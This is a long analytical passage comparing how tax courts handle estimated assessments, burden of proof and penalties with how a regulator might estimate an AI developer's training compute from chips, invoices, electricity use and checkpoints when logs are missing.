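A taxpayer's believable denial is sometimes enough to defeat a report of income. Procedurally Taxing's *Thumbs Up on No Income Even When IRS Serves up 1099 DIV* describes a taxpayer called Ebert, whom a payer had reported as receiving dividends. He tried to trace them through the paying agent but learned nothing useful. He won after testifying that three of the quarterly payments had never reached him. Under section 6201(d) of the tax code, a taxpayer who cooperates and reasonably disputes such a report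 can also require the IRS to produce evidence beyond it.

These answers work better against a false accusation than against an inflated estimate. Once the IRS connects a pizzeria with some unreported sales, the presumption covers its whole estimate, including its assumptions about crust size and waste. An honest owner whose records are gone may know that the figure is too high but be unable to show it. *Heyman* left open whether the loss of papers could ever excuse a taxpayer from the burden. A developer without usage logs would have the same difficulty if it had to show that a hall of accelerators stood idle for a month, although its electricity bills might help.

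## How courts review the estimate and the separate question of fault

Whoever has the burden of proof, courts can examine how officials made an estimate, and can correct it or throw it out. In *Rahman* (2002), the Court of Appeal explained that tribunals usually decided whether a VAT assessment was valid, meaning that the officers had used their best judgment, before they looked at the amount. A tribunal judges validity only on the material the officers had when they made the assessment, but it makes its own estimate of the amount and can also use anything either side has found since.

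Between 1980 and 2004, judges made attacks on validity much harder to win and told tribunals to concentrate on the amount.

### From *Van Boeckel* to *Rahman*

*Van Boeckel*, a 1980 High Court case, concerned a pub. Customs and Excise, which collected VAT before HMRC, had tested its trade for five weeks and projected the results over the whole assessment period. The taxpayer argued that the officers should have investigated more before billing him. Mr Justice Woolf refused to require exhaustive investigations, though he accepted that reasonable inquiries were good practice because they would avoid many appeals. Officers did have to take account of whatever their inquiries turned up. They would also misuse the power if they chose a figure they believed was more than the trader could possibly owe and left him to reduce it on appeal.

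The tribunal in that case had found that the bill should be lower to allow for pilferage. The taxpayer said this showed that the officers had not used their best judgment. Woolf disagreed, because a tribunal can reach a different figure even when the officers' view was reasonable.

The first hearing of *Rahman*, the case about the Indian restaurant, shows what could go wrong when a tribunal started by asking whether the assessment was valid. Two members heard the appeal in 1997. One objected to the officers' treatment of stock, their average markup on wine, their sample of meal bills and their rounding, and concluded that the officers had not used best judgment. The chairman disagreed and used his casting vote. The dissenting member took no part in deciding the amount, apparently because he thought his job was done. The chairman seems to have thought that a valid assessment needed no further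 check. So nobody properly reviewed the figure, which included drinks the officers had counted twice.

In 1998 Mr Justice Carnwath sent the case back for another hearing and said that a tribunal could not reject an assessment as invalid merely because it would have used its judgment differently. The tribunal needed a much stronger finding, such as that the officers had acted dishonestly, vindictively or capriciously, or that the estimate was "wholly unreasonable". He thought such findings would be rare and that the tribunal's main concern should be whether the amount was fair.

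The next tribunal found the double counting, and the bill fell by more than half. The case reached the Court of Appeal in 2002, almost eight years after the assessment. Lord Justice Chadwick explained there how a tribunal should interpret a large gap between its own figure and the officers':

- The tribunal may have made different assumptions, for example about wastage. This does not make the officers' assumptions unreasonable.
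- The officers may have made a mistake. The tribunal should then ask whether someone making an honest and genuine attempt at a reasoned figure could have made it.
- If nobody can explain the gap, the tribunal may infer that the officers' figure was arbitrary.

Chadwick advised tribunals to work out first how much tax the trader owed. If the answer was close to the officers' figure, there was little point in asking whether they had used their best judgment. If it was far off, the tribunal could investigate why, but it could also simply substitute the correct amount.

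### The bird dealer's 42 days

*Pegasus Birds* showed judges how expensive an attack on validity could become. The High Court's *Customs and Excise v Pegasus Birds Ltd* (2003) gives the history. Brett Hammond, the company's director, pleaded guilty in 1996 to VAT offences. He and another dealer, Eric Foster, had bought live birds in Belgium and the Netherlands and sold them in England for cash, without proper records. Hammond admitted 18 buying trips. Customs counted 166 and calculated the company's VAT from them:

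- Birds worth £18,688 on each of 166 trips cost £3.10 million.
- Pegasus's share was 57%, a figure based on some of a Dutch dealer's invoices, which makes £1.77 million.
- A markup of 150% turns that into £4.42 million of sales.
- VAT at the 17.5% rate of the time was 7/47 of a price that included it, or about £658,000.

The bill was £658,388. The cost per trip came from a single trip in May 1995, and the company's accountant put a normal van-load at £5,000 to £6,000. With 18 trips at £5,500 each, the same calculation gives a bill of about £21,000. Nearly all of the disputed tax therefore depended on the number of trips and the cost of each, but the company hardly argued about the amount. In its extended notice of appeal, 11 of the 12 paragraphs were about the officer's judgment and one sentence was about the tax due.

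The hearing took 42 days over eight months, making it the second-longest VAT appeal ever. The company's accountant, who also represented it, accused the officer of acting vindictively and capriciously and cross-examined him for seven days. The company also looked into the officer's childhood, because he and Hammond had grown up within two miles of each other and both liked birds. The accountant's costs were about £1 million, more than the tax in dispute.

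The tribunal cancelled the whole assessment and remarked that it would have put the tax at no more than £27,000. Comparing this lower figure with the officer's estimate was unfair to Customs, because the tribunal had refused to consider the foreign suppliers' statements when it looked at the amount, although the officer had properly used them.

The High Court restored the assessment in 2003, and the Court of Appeal agreed in July 2004. According to Taxation (2004), the appeal judges thought that Customs had good reason to be sceptical of information from a fraudster, and that he had to show the correct amount.

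Carnwath, by then an appeal judge, wrote the guidance that tribunals still follow. Their main task is to find the correct amount of tax, and the hearing should focus on that in all but very exceptional cases. A trader who accuses officers of dishonesty must set out the accusation in full beforehand, and Customs must answer it in writing before anyone may cross-examine the officers. Even if officers failed to use best judgment, the tribunal need not cancel the assessment. It should ask whether the failure is so serious that justice requires cancellation, or whether correcting the figure would be enough.

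There are good reasons for this change, since VAT law aims to collect the right amount and a trader who hid sales should not escape all tax because an officer was careless. But the change is hardest on honest traders without records, who can criticise the officers' method but may have no evidence of the right figure. It also gives officers less reason to be careful, because a poor estimate is usually just corrected.

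### *Sintra* and the unread bank statements

The Upper Tribunal's *The Commissioners for HMRC v Sintra Global, Inc & Anor* (2024) shows how far the courts have taken this approach. HMRC alleged that two companies controlled by a British businessman, Parul Malde, had smuggled beer and wine into the UK and sold it without paying VAT or excise duty. The companies, Sintra SA, based in Belize, and its successor, Sintra Global, based in Panama, gave HMRC no trading records.

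An HMRC officer, also called Foster, estimated the sales of the Belizean company, Sintra SA, from the books of one of its suppliers, York Wines. The books covered only some years, and they showed far more alcohol going to Sintra SA than its bank payments could account for. He assumed that the rest was smuggled stock bought outside the banking system. He calculated the ratio of total purchases to bank payments and applied it to the years the books didn't cover.

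Suppose, with invented figures, that the supplier's books show £5 million of sales and the buyer's bank statements show £2 million of payments. Total purchases are then 2.5 times the bank payments, so £4 million of bank payments in a later year implies £10 million of purchases. Foster then added a markup of 19.61%, an external comparison based on the average gross profits of wholesalers, which in this example gives sales of £11.96 million. His actual estimate of the VAT due for 2004 to 2012 was £11,749,664.

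HMRC also had York Wines' bank statements, which could have shown what the supplier really received, but Foster never looked at them. He said that looking at them "didn't occur to me at the time". After a three-month hearing, the First-tier Tribunal did not believe him. It found that he had deliberately ignored the statements and so had not fairly considered the material he had. It concluded in 2022 that the whole assessment was bad.

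In November 2024 the Upper Tribunal held that this was wrong in law. The lower tribunal had treated the phrase "fairly consider" from *Van Boeckel* as the test, despite the warning against this in *Pegasus Birds*. It should have asked whether the officer had made an honest and genuine attempt at a reasoned figure. It had called some of his evidence "clearly misleading" but had not found him dishonest. It had also cancelled the assessment without asking whether a fair figure could replace it. The Upper Tribunal read *Pegasus Birds* as allowing cancellation only in the most egregious cases, typically those involving an officer's dishonesty or corruption.

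HMRC argued that the unread statements could only have increased the bill. Foster had assumed that all the payments from Sintra SA's account went to York Wines. If only £1 million of the £2 million in the example had gone there, the ratio would rise from 2.5 to 5, and the estimate for the later year would double. Malde's lawyers replied that results like these showed the method was not credible. The objection is serious because better data should make a sound method more believable, and here they might have made it less so. The Upper Tribunal had not heard enough evidence to decide, so it sent the question of the assessment back to the First-tier Tribunal.

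### Estimates with nothing behind them

American courts have no best-judgment test, but they will not uphold an estimate that has no foundation. In *United States v. Janis* (1976), Los Angeles police had seized five days of betting records from Max Janis under a warrant that a state judge later found defective. The IRS used those records to calculate that he owed $89,026.09 in betting tax for 77 days. Janis argued that the government could not use the records, which were the only basis for the assessment, because the search was unlawful.

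The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the assessment would be "naked" without the seized records, and that an assessment is arbitrary if the taxpayer proves it has no foundation at all. But it held that the IRS could use the records because state police had made the search in good faith and the tax case was a federal civil one. It sent the case back without deciding whether five days of betting could fairly represent 77 days.

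In *Portillo v. Commissioner* (1991), the Fifth Circuit rejected an estimate that had some evidence behind it. Ramon Portillo, a painting subcontractor, reported $10,800 from one contractor, but the contractor told the IRS he had paid Portillo $35,305. The IRS believed the contractor and taxed Portillo on the difference. The court held that this was arbitrary because the IRS had chosen one man's word over the other's. The IRS could have looked for supporting evidence in Portillo's bank deposits, spending or net worth. The decision protects people who dispute a third party's report, but it is little help when the IRS has already analysed their deposits.

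An American taxpayer can also defeat an estimate that has a basis, because *Helvering v. Taylor* (1935) does not require him to prove the exact tax. The British rule in *Bi-Flex* is stricter, but it matters less when a tribunal follows *Pegasus Birds*, because the tribunal must then look for the right amount itself, as far as the evidence allows. German appeal judges require the lower court to explain the estimate it chose.

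### Amount and fault

These cases all concern how much tax someone owes. A penalty depends on how the person behaved, which the tax authority normally has to prove. In *Brady v Group Lotus*, a British case of 1987, Lord Justice Mustill explained that a court does not have to choose between innocence and fraud. Only one can be true, but the evidence may prove neither. A company that cannot prove its unexplained receipts were innocent loses its appeal against the tax, but the tax authority cannot impose a penalty for fraud unless it proves that they were fraudulent.

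In the United States, the burden of proof moves to the IRS and the standard rises when the IRS seeks the civil fraud penalty, which is 75% of the tax underpaid because of fraud. The IRS must prove fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a standard between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. In Britain, HMRC also has to prove the conduct, but on the balance of probabilities.

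British penalties for wrong returns rise with the degree of fault. The Upper Tribunal's *New Claire Wine v HMRC Final Decision* (2026) sets out the rates, which the taxpayer can reduce by disclosing the error:

| Conduct | Penalty, as a share of the tax understated | How far back HMRC may assess |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | 30% | 4 years for VAT, 6 for corporation tax |
| Deliberate but not concealed | 70% | 20 years |
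| Deliberate and concealed | 100% | 20 years |

The tax for any one year does not depend on fault, although proof of deliberate conduct lets HMRC bill for more years.

New Claire Wine was an alcohol trader with very poor records. HMRC compared its purchases, sales and stock, and found large volumes of wine missing from the books, including 9,700 cases of one brand. The First-tier Tribunal based its finding of deliberate conduct on what the directors had done, rather than on the missing records themselves. They had traded through their own cards and bank accounts, and had chosen to buy and sell the 9,700 cases off the record. The tribunal concluded that, with so many anomalies, they must have known the returns were wrong.

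The company appealed, arguing that deliberately understating tax is dishonest and that HMRC had never accused it of dishonesty. The Upper Tribunal accepted that deliberate conduct is a serious charge, which HMRC must plead clearly, put to the witnesses and prove. But it relied on a 2021 Supreme Court decision, *HMRC v Tooth*, which defined the charge as an intention to mislead HMRC. Tooth had no such intention, because a software fault had led him to enter a loss in the wrong box and he had explained the entry elsewhere on the form. According to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Court Backs Higher Tax Penalty Over Suppressed Alcohol Sales* (2026), the tribunal upheld the higher penalty, and HMRC's combined tax claim was £427,310.

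A regulator that followed this reasoning could not fine a developer for hiding its logs merely because they were missing.

### Why penalties need their own rules

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a person facing a criminal charge is presumed innocent until proved guilty. A tax penalty meant to punish and deter usually counts as a criminal charge, even if the country calls it civil, because the European Court of Human Rights looks at the penalty's nature and severity.

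In *Janosevic v. Sweden* (2002), the Swedish tax authority had found a taxi operator's books so poor that it estimated his income. It then added surcharges, set as a percentage of the extra tax, without having to prove intent or negligence. The European Court of Human Rights held that the surcharges were criminal charges, but that states may use presumptions if they keep them within reasonable limits and leave the accused a means of defence. The Swedish rules met this test because Swedish courts could cancel or reduce a surcharge if the error was excusable or the surcharge would be clearly unreasonable. The European court ruled against Sweden, however, for delaying his access to a court while it enforced the debt.

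Under *Janosevic*, a state may presume fault when it imposes a fairly standard surcharge. British courts have reasoned similarly about traders who hold alcohol or tobacco on which nobody has paid duty. In *Euro Wines* (2018), the Court of Appeal accepted a law that put the burden of proof on the trader, because the penalty did not depend on fault, traders in these goods knew the risks, and a trader could still avoid the penalty by showing a reasonable excuse.

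### Who proves the tax behind the penalty

The burden of proof is harder to assign when someone challenges a penalty by denying that any tax was due. The tax authority must prove the misconduct, but the taxpayer normally has to prove that the tax was not due. In *Sintra* the two rules conflicted. Sintra Global could not appeal against its £8.9 million VAT bill because it had neither deposited the money nor proved that doing so would cause hardship. It could still appeal against the penalty of about £8.7 million for failing to register for VAT, and Malde could appeal against the notices that made him personally liable. Both argued that Sintra Global had never sold alcohol in the UK.

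The First-tier Tribunal put the burden of proof on HMRC, and HMRC failed to meet it. After 2011, the paperwork for the seized loads named a Polish company as the owner, and the tribunal was not satisfied that the alcohol sold in the UK had belonged to Sintra Global.

The Upper Tribunal agreed about the burden in 2024. It reasoned that an appeal against a penalty remains a penalty appeal even if the argument is about the tax, so the presumption of innocence applies unless there is a good reason for an exception. It found no such reason because the penalties were very large and required deliberate conduct, ownership of the alcohol was central to the alleged failure, and no court had already decided that point. It refused to follow *Zaman*, a 2022 decision by other Upper Tribunal judges that had put the burden on the taxpayer.

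The Upper Tribunal accepted an exception for the size of the tax evaded. For an older penalty of £11.2 million based on Sintra SA's VAT, HMRC had to prove the evasion and the dishonesty, while Malde had to disprove the amount. The tribunal followed *Khan* (2006), in which Carnwath warned that the opposite rule would make penalties unworkable in many cases and tend to favour people who had kept no records.

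Although the burden was on HMRC, the missing records could still matter. The lower tribunal had decided where the alcohol was sold before asking whether Malde controlled Sintra Global. The Upper Tribunal called this an error, though not one that changed the result. If Malde did control the company, he should have been able to produce its trading records, and a tribunal could consider drawing an inference from his failure to do so. It would then weigh that inference with the other evidence.

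HMRC appealed again. In *The Commissioners for HMRC v Sintra Global, Inc & Anor* (2025), Sir Launcelot Henderson concluded in the Court of Appeal that *Zaman* was right in substance. Singh (2026) explains in *Court of Appeal considers burden of proof in penalty appeals* that a taxpayer who attacks a penalty by denying the underlying tax must prove that he does not owe it. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the court still accepted that tax penalties probably count as criminal charges, and that HMRC must prove the facts that justify a penalty. But the court did not regard the underlying tax as one of those facts.

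The choice of rule matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose a tribunal cannot tell whether Sintra Global sold any alcohol in the UK. Under the Upper Tribunal's rule, the penalty fails. Under the Court of Appeal's rule, the tribunal must treat the tax as due, and HMRC then has to prove only that the failure to register was deliberate and that Malde was responsible. The Court of Appeal's rule is consistent, since the company would also have lost an appeal against the tax itself. But it lets doubt about whether the company did anything wrong count against a person facing a multimillion-pound penalty, and the company never contested the tax first, perhaps because it could not afford to.

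The UK Supreme Court gave Malde and Sintra Global permission to appeal in March 2026 and heard the case on 2 and 3 November, according to its case page, *Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs (Respondent) v Sintra Global Inc*. The court had not published a judgment by early December.

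## Estimating AI compute when accelerator logs are missing

A regulator without usage logs can estimate training compute from circumstantial evidence, much as an auditor estimates sales. It can usually find out how many chips a developer had, for how long, and how much electricity they used. It is harder to find out how fast the chips ran and what they were used for.

### Two formulas

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers two ways to calculate training compute. The hardware-based formula multiplies four numbers:

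C = N × L × H × U

- C is the training compute, in FLOP.
- N is the number of chips.
- L is the time they ran, in seconds.
- H is the peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second.
- U is the utilisation.

If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used Nvidia H100 accelerators for 370,000 chip-hours. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 TFLOP/s, or 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

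The architecture-based formula needs no information about chips. For large language models of a standard design, the dense transformer, it is approximately:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, explains where the 6 comes from. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

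In tax terms this is a unit-and-volume calculation. Tokens are the units, and 6 × P takes the place of the price.

D counts a token each time the model processes it. In another of the Commission's examples, a developer ran 61 billion tokens through a model with 2.6 billion parameters 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens and 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A regulator that found only the data files and assumed a single pass would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164.

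The parameter count, P, can also make the estimate wrong. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, counting all of them would overstate the compute by a factor of 15.

The two formulas give similar results when the developer discloses all the inputs. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count, a difference of about 6%. When outsiders have to guess some inputs, the results can differ by up to a factor of two. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that a regulator ask developers for both figures and treat a gap of more than ten times as evidence of a false report.

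### Utilisation without logs

Utilisation is the hardest of the four hardware numbers to recover. Manufacturers publish peak speeds, and invoices show how many chips the developer had and when. But a chip's average speed depends on the software it was running, which invoices don't record.

Published ranges for utilisation are wide. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the research organisation fills gaps in its database of AI models, puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30–50%. Erben and colleagues give 20–60%. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for the main stage of training on Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and connections. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) uses 40% to work out how large a cluster the biggest training runs needed.

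Each of these figures is an external comparison. An internal comparison would take the utilisation from the same developer's other work, and *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two models for legal and other professional work, contains one. The developer measured utilisation while it trained the small model, then used those percentages in the Commission's hardware formula for the large one:

| Stage of training | Utilisation measured on the small model |
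|---|---|
| Further training on documents | 85.0% ± 1.2 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 66.4% ± 1.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, first stage | 35.0% ± 16.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, second stage | 56.3% ± 19.3 |

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers. The chips were less busy in the first stage of this training because the tasks were short and varied and the chips had to wait for scores.

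With these percentages the large model took 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. At 100% utilisation it would have taken 7.1 × 10²³, far below 10²⁵, so errors in the percentages could not have changed its legal position. But the percentages vary between stages, so a regulator that has logs for only part of a run could get a wrong estimate if the missing weeks belong to a different stage. A tax inspector would have the same problem estimating a seaside café's January sales from its June sales.

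The 85% also looks high beside the 20–60% range. It may be the share of time that the chips were busy, which monitoring software often reports and which can be close to 100% while a chip runs well below its peak speed. A regulator would need to know whether a developer's percentage measures busy time or the share of peak speed achieved, because using busy time in the formula would overstate the compute.

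Peak speed also depends on the number format, meaning how many binary digits the chip uses for each number. According to Erben and colleagues, going from 16 digits to 8 typically doubles it. If programs with different formats share a chip and the utilisation records cannot separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the shortest format, which may overstate the compute. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a small medical model. Its developers reported using one chip for one week, but the settings they left out could change the total fourfold.

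### Chips, invoices and net worth

A developer's stock of chips is the closest equivalent to a taxpayer's net worth. The regulator lists the chips the developer held when the period began, adds purchases and rentals, and subtracts sales and expired rentals to get N for each part of the period. As in a net worth case, an error in the opening figure affects every later one. For example, a regulator that overlooked a hall of chips bought the year before would underestimate N for the whole period.

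The comparison is imperfect because a rise in net worth is money that a person must have received, while a developer's chips show only how much computing it could have done. Estimating compute from chips is more like estimating a pizzeria's sales from the size of its ovens.

Even outsiders can estimate chip stocks fairly closely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses financial filings, analysts' estimates and companies' statements about electrical power to estimate how much computing capacity five leading developers had at the end of 2025. Its estimate for OpenAI is the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 1.25 and 2.19 million. The range for Google DeepMind is wider, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Epoch AI does not know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other AI services.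 A regulator that could demand the purchase records would avoid most of this uncertainty.

Many developers rent their chips, so an assessor can estimate their compute from the cloud company's invoices, as a tax assessor estimates income from bank statements. Epoch AI treated OpenAI's cloud spending in 2024 as covering all its computing, since OpenAI owned very little hardware that year.

Denain and Wu use a formula that converts FLOP into dollars. Turned round, it converts an invoice into FLOP:

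FLOP = (dollars ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × H × U

They assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and utilisation of 15–35%. Under those assumptions, a $10 million invoice could represent anywhere from 1.8 × 10²⁴ to 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the highest estimate is more than four and a half times the lowest. If the invoice states the number of chip-hours, the price no longer matters, and the highest estimate is about two and a third times the lowest because of the uncertainty about utilisation.

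Outsiders who have no invoices face much wider ranges than these. Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three grades. If the main facts are public and only utilisation is a guess, it expects the true figure to be within a factor of three of its estimate nine times out of ten. The margin rises to a factor of ten when there is more ambiguity, and to about 31 when the hardware and training time are also guesses, as they were for OpenAI's GPT-4.

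As a last resort, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its test scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the model's score. The method resembles applying a trade-average markup and has a similar flaw. It would overstate the compute used by a developer with unusually efficient training methods, who can get the same scores from less compute.

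### Electricity and flour

A regulator can estimate a data centre's computing from its electricity use, much as a tax authority can estimate a pizzeria's sales from its flour purchases. The chips cannot run without electricity, and the outside supplier that sells it keeps its own records. The regulator can divide the electricity used by the power that a server draws to get the hours of operation, then put those hours into the hardware formula. Erben and colleagues suggest this as a cross-check on a developer's own figures.

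The estimate needs a realistic figure for the power each server draws. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, studied servers that hold eight H100s and have a rated maximum power of 10.2 kilowatts. Even demanding training work drew no more than 76% of that on average. Estimates of energy use based on the rated power were wrong by 27–37%, while a statistical model based on the number of operations was wrong by about 11%.

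Suppose 4,000 H100s, in 500 of these servers, use 1,860 megawatt-hours. That is enough electricity to run them for about 15 days at the manufacturer's rated power, or 20 days at 76% of it. If the servers actually drew 76%, a regulator that assumed the rated power would underestimate the running time by about a quarter.

A regulator has to estimate operations from energy, which is harder than calculating energy from operations, as Newkirk and colleagues did. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much energy an Nvidia A100, an older chip, uses per operation. This varied about twofold within a single number format and about 25-fold across formats. They concluded that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden compute if the operator is trying to deceive the regulator. An auditor estimating sales from flour would face the same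 difficulty if one pizzeria's crusts could contain 25 times as much flour as another's.

That result applies to a developer determined to cheat. The twofold range includes artificial cases, such as multiplying by zeros, so honest training would probably vary less. If part of a run has logs, the regulator can also calculate that part's ratio of compute to electricity use and apply it to the rest, as long as the developer was doing the same kind of work throughout.

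Electricity use is better evidence of whether the chips were working at all. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of data centres' effects on the power supply, a facility with idle chips still draws 20–25% of its full power. A developer that says its chips stood idle for a month could support this with a bill near that level, even if it has no other records. But a high bill does not show whether the chips were training models or serving users, because the review finds that the two need comparable amounts of power.

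Much finer power measurements can show what type of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and sampled the current 10 million times a second. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were new to it, but it did not identify the model. The probe must be in place while the chip is running, so it cannot help a regulator that discovers a gap in the records a year later. A meter for the whole building might be easier to install, but *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested its detection method on simulated data because real measurements were not available.

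### Job records, checkpoints and weights

Developers have business reasons to keep other records of their computing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says leading companies probably track compute meticulously to control costs and plan infrastructure, and notes that companies must reserve chips months ahead for the largest training runs. These records may survive in a finance or planning department after the chip logs are gone.

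A scheduler is the program that assigns jobs to chips, and its records usually show who started a job, how many chips it used and when it ended. This is enough for N and L. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) uses records of this kind to reconstruct the development of Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. It measures each of 3,534 logged training runs in chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. To convert chip-hours to FLOP, a regulator would still need the utilisation.

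P comes from the finished model. The weights file holds the parameters and so shows how many there are, and the accompanying settings show how many work on each token. D can come from checkpoints, which are copies of the model that the developer saves during training so that training can restart after a failure. A checkpoint often includes the number of training steps completed so far, and multiplying that by the tokens in each step gives D. Epoch AI made this calculation for the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, which reported 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens in total.

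Two checkpoints, one from each side of a gap in the logs, are especially useful because the difference between their step counts shows how much training took place in between, so the regulator doesn't need a utilisation figure. The result would leave out steps repeated after a crash and any other model trained in the same weeks. Unlike an invoice, a checkpoint is the developer's own record, so a dishonest developer could alter or delete it.

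### A 20-day gap

An invented example shows how much the gap matters. A developer trains a model on 4,000 H100s for 60 days. It has logs for 40 of those days, which show an average utilisation of 45%. The logs for the other 20 days are missing. The 40 logged days are 3,456,000 seconds, so the compute the regulator can document is:

4,000 × 3,456,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.45 = 6.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP

In the other 20 days, the chips could have done up to 6.84 × 10²⁴ FLOP at full peak speed. The total depends on what share of that the regulator adds:

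| Utilisation assumed for the gap | Compute in the gap (10²⁴ FLOP) | Total (10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (chips idle) | 0 | 6.15 |
| 20% | 1.37 | 7.5 |
| 45% (as in the logged days) | 3.08 | 9.2 |
| 56% | 3.83 | 10.0 |
| 60% | 4.10 | 10.3 |
| 100% | 6.84 | 13.0 |

If the regulator fills the gap at the logged rate of 45%, the total is 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. At 100%, the total is 1.30 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the threshold. The total passes the threshold once the assumed utilisation exceeds about 56%, which is near the top of the 20–60% range and above Epoch AI's 30–50%. Typical industry rates therefore mostly put the model below the threshold, but not by enough to rule out that it is above. The possible totals run from 33% below the 45% estimate to 41% above it, which is wider than the 30% error that the Commission allows in a developer's own figures.

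The true total could exceed the figure in the 100% row, because that row assumes 16-bit numbers. If the developer had switched to 8-bit numbers during the gap, and this doubled the peak speed, the total would reach 10²⁵ at only 28% utilisation.

Electricity records would narrow the range only a little. If the servers used as much electricity per day in the gap as on the logged days, the chips were clearly not idle, and 45% utilisation is a natural estimate. But if the energy per operation can vary twofold even within one number format, the same electricity could in the extreme case have powered twice the compute, which would mean 90% utilisation and a total of 1.23 × 10²⁵.

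Checkpoints could settle the matter. Suppose the model is a dense transformer with 200 billion parameters, and the step counts in its checkpoints show that it processed 2.4 trillion tokens during the 20 days. The compute in the gap is then 6 × 200 billion × 2.4 trillion, or 2.88 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which brings the total to 9.0 × 10²⁴. This implies 42% utilisation in the gap, close to the logged rate. A 6% error in the formula, as with Llama, would not affect the conclusion, but a twofold underestimate would, because the total would then be 1.19 × 10²⁵.

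### What the chips were working on

The example so far has assumed that the chips only trained one model, but a developer also uses its chips to serve customers, test ideas and train models it never releases. A threshold applies to a single model, so the regulator has to measure the total compute and work out how much of it went into that model. Erben and colleagues point out that multiplying a customer's number of chips by the time available gives only an upper limit on the size of its training run. Even a good log for each chip may not be enough, because current utilisation measurements cannot separate two programs that share a chip.

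An upper limit is still useful for a small developer. At peak speed, 320 H100s would need about a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP with 16-bit numbers, so a company that never had more than that and did not use a shorter number format could not have trained a 10²⁵ FLOP model in less time. The limit is useless for the largest companies. OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about four hours if they all worked on one model at 40% utilisation.

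Work other than training is the counterpart of untaxed deposits. A regulator that counts every chip-hour will attribute customer service and abandoned research to the model. The error could be very large:

- According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between serving users and research, including training.
- Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The figures for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%.
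- López-Rauhut and colleagues found that final training took less than 4% of the compute spent on the main parts of Moshi. Debugging and failed runs took almost 14%.

Together, the two OpenAI figures would put its final training runs at about 5% of its computing, although the figures come from different years. Denain and Wu calculated shares of spending, and research runs tend to use chips less efficiently than final training, so final training's share of FLOP is probably higher. Moshi was also an unusually novel project. In total, developing its more conventional language model took about 6.5 times the compute of the final run, compared with about 40 times for the main speech model.

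In the 20-day example, suppose a quarter of the chips were serving customers during the gap. The other 3,000 could have added at most 5.13 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and they would need a utilisation of 75%, instead of 56%, to take the total past 10²⁵. As with loans and gifts, the developer is likely to have the evidence. A company that charges for its service should have bills showing how much its customers used it, but the only record of an abandoned experiment may be a line in a scheduler.

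Even if the regulator knows what every job was, it has to decide which jobs count. The Commission tells developers of the largest models to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. They need not count safety tests, or exploratory research that only informed their staff. But if a developer uses one model to write training text for another and does not publish the text, it must count the compute used to write all of it, including any text it discarded. Writing training text uses a model in the same way as answering customers, so even a probe on the power cable might not distinguish the compute that counts from the compute that doesn't.

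Another difficulty is that many developers start from an existing model. The *Thomson* figure of 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP covers only the developer's own work, not the training of the publicly available model it built on, whereas Epoch AI's totals include such base models. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) compared reported chip-hours for 119 models with the chip-hours implied by their FLOP figures and found inconsistencies for 19 of them, often because the FLOP figure included a base model and the chip-hours did not.

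Sorting the jobs may be manageable. In the Moshi records, 13% of the runs accounted for nearly 89% of the compute, so a regulator could concentrate on the few hundred largest jobs and ask the developer to explain each one, much as investigators did with the deposits of the Catskill Mountains hotel. This works only if a record of the separate jobs survives, because invoices and electricity bills alone would show only one total for everything the chips did.

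## What current AI law lets a regulator presume

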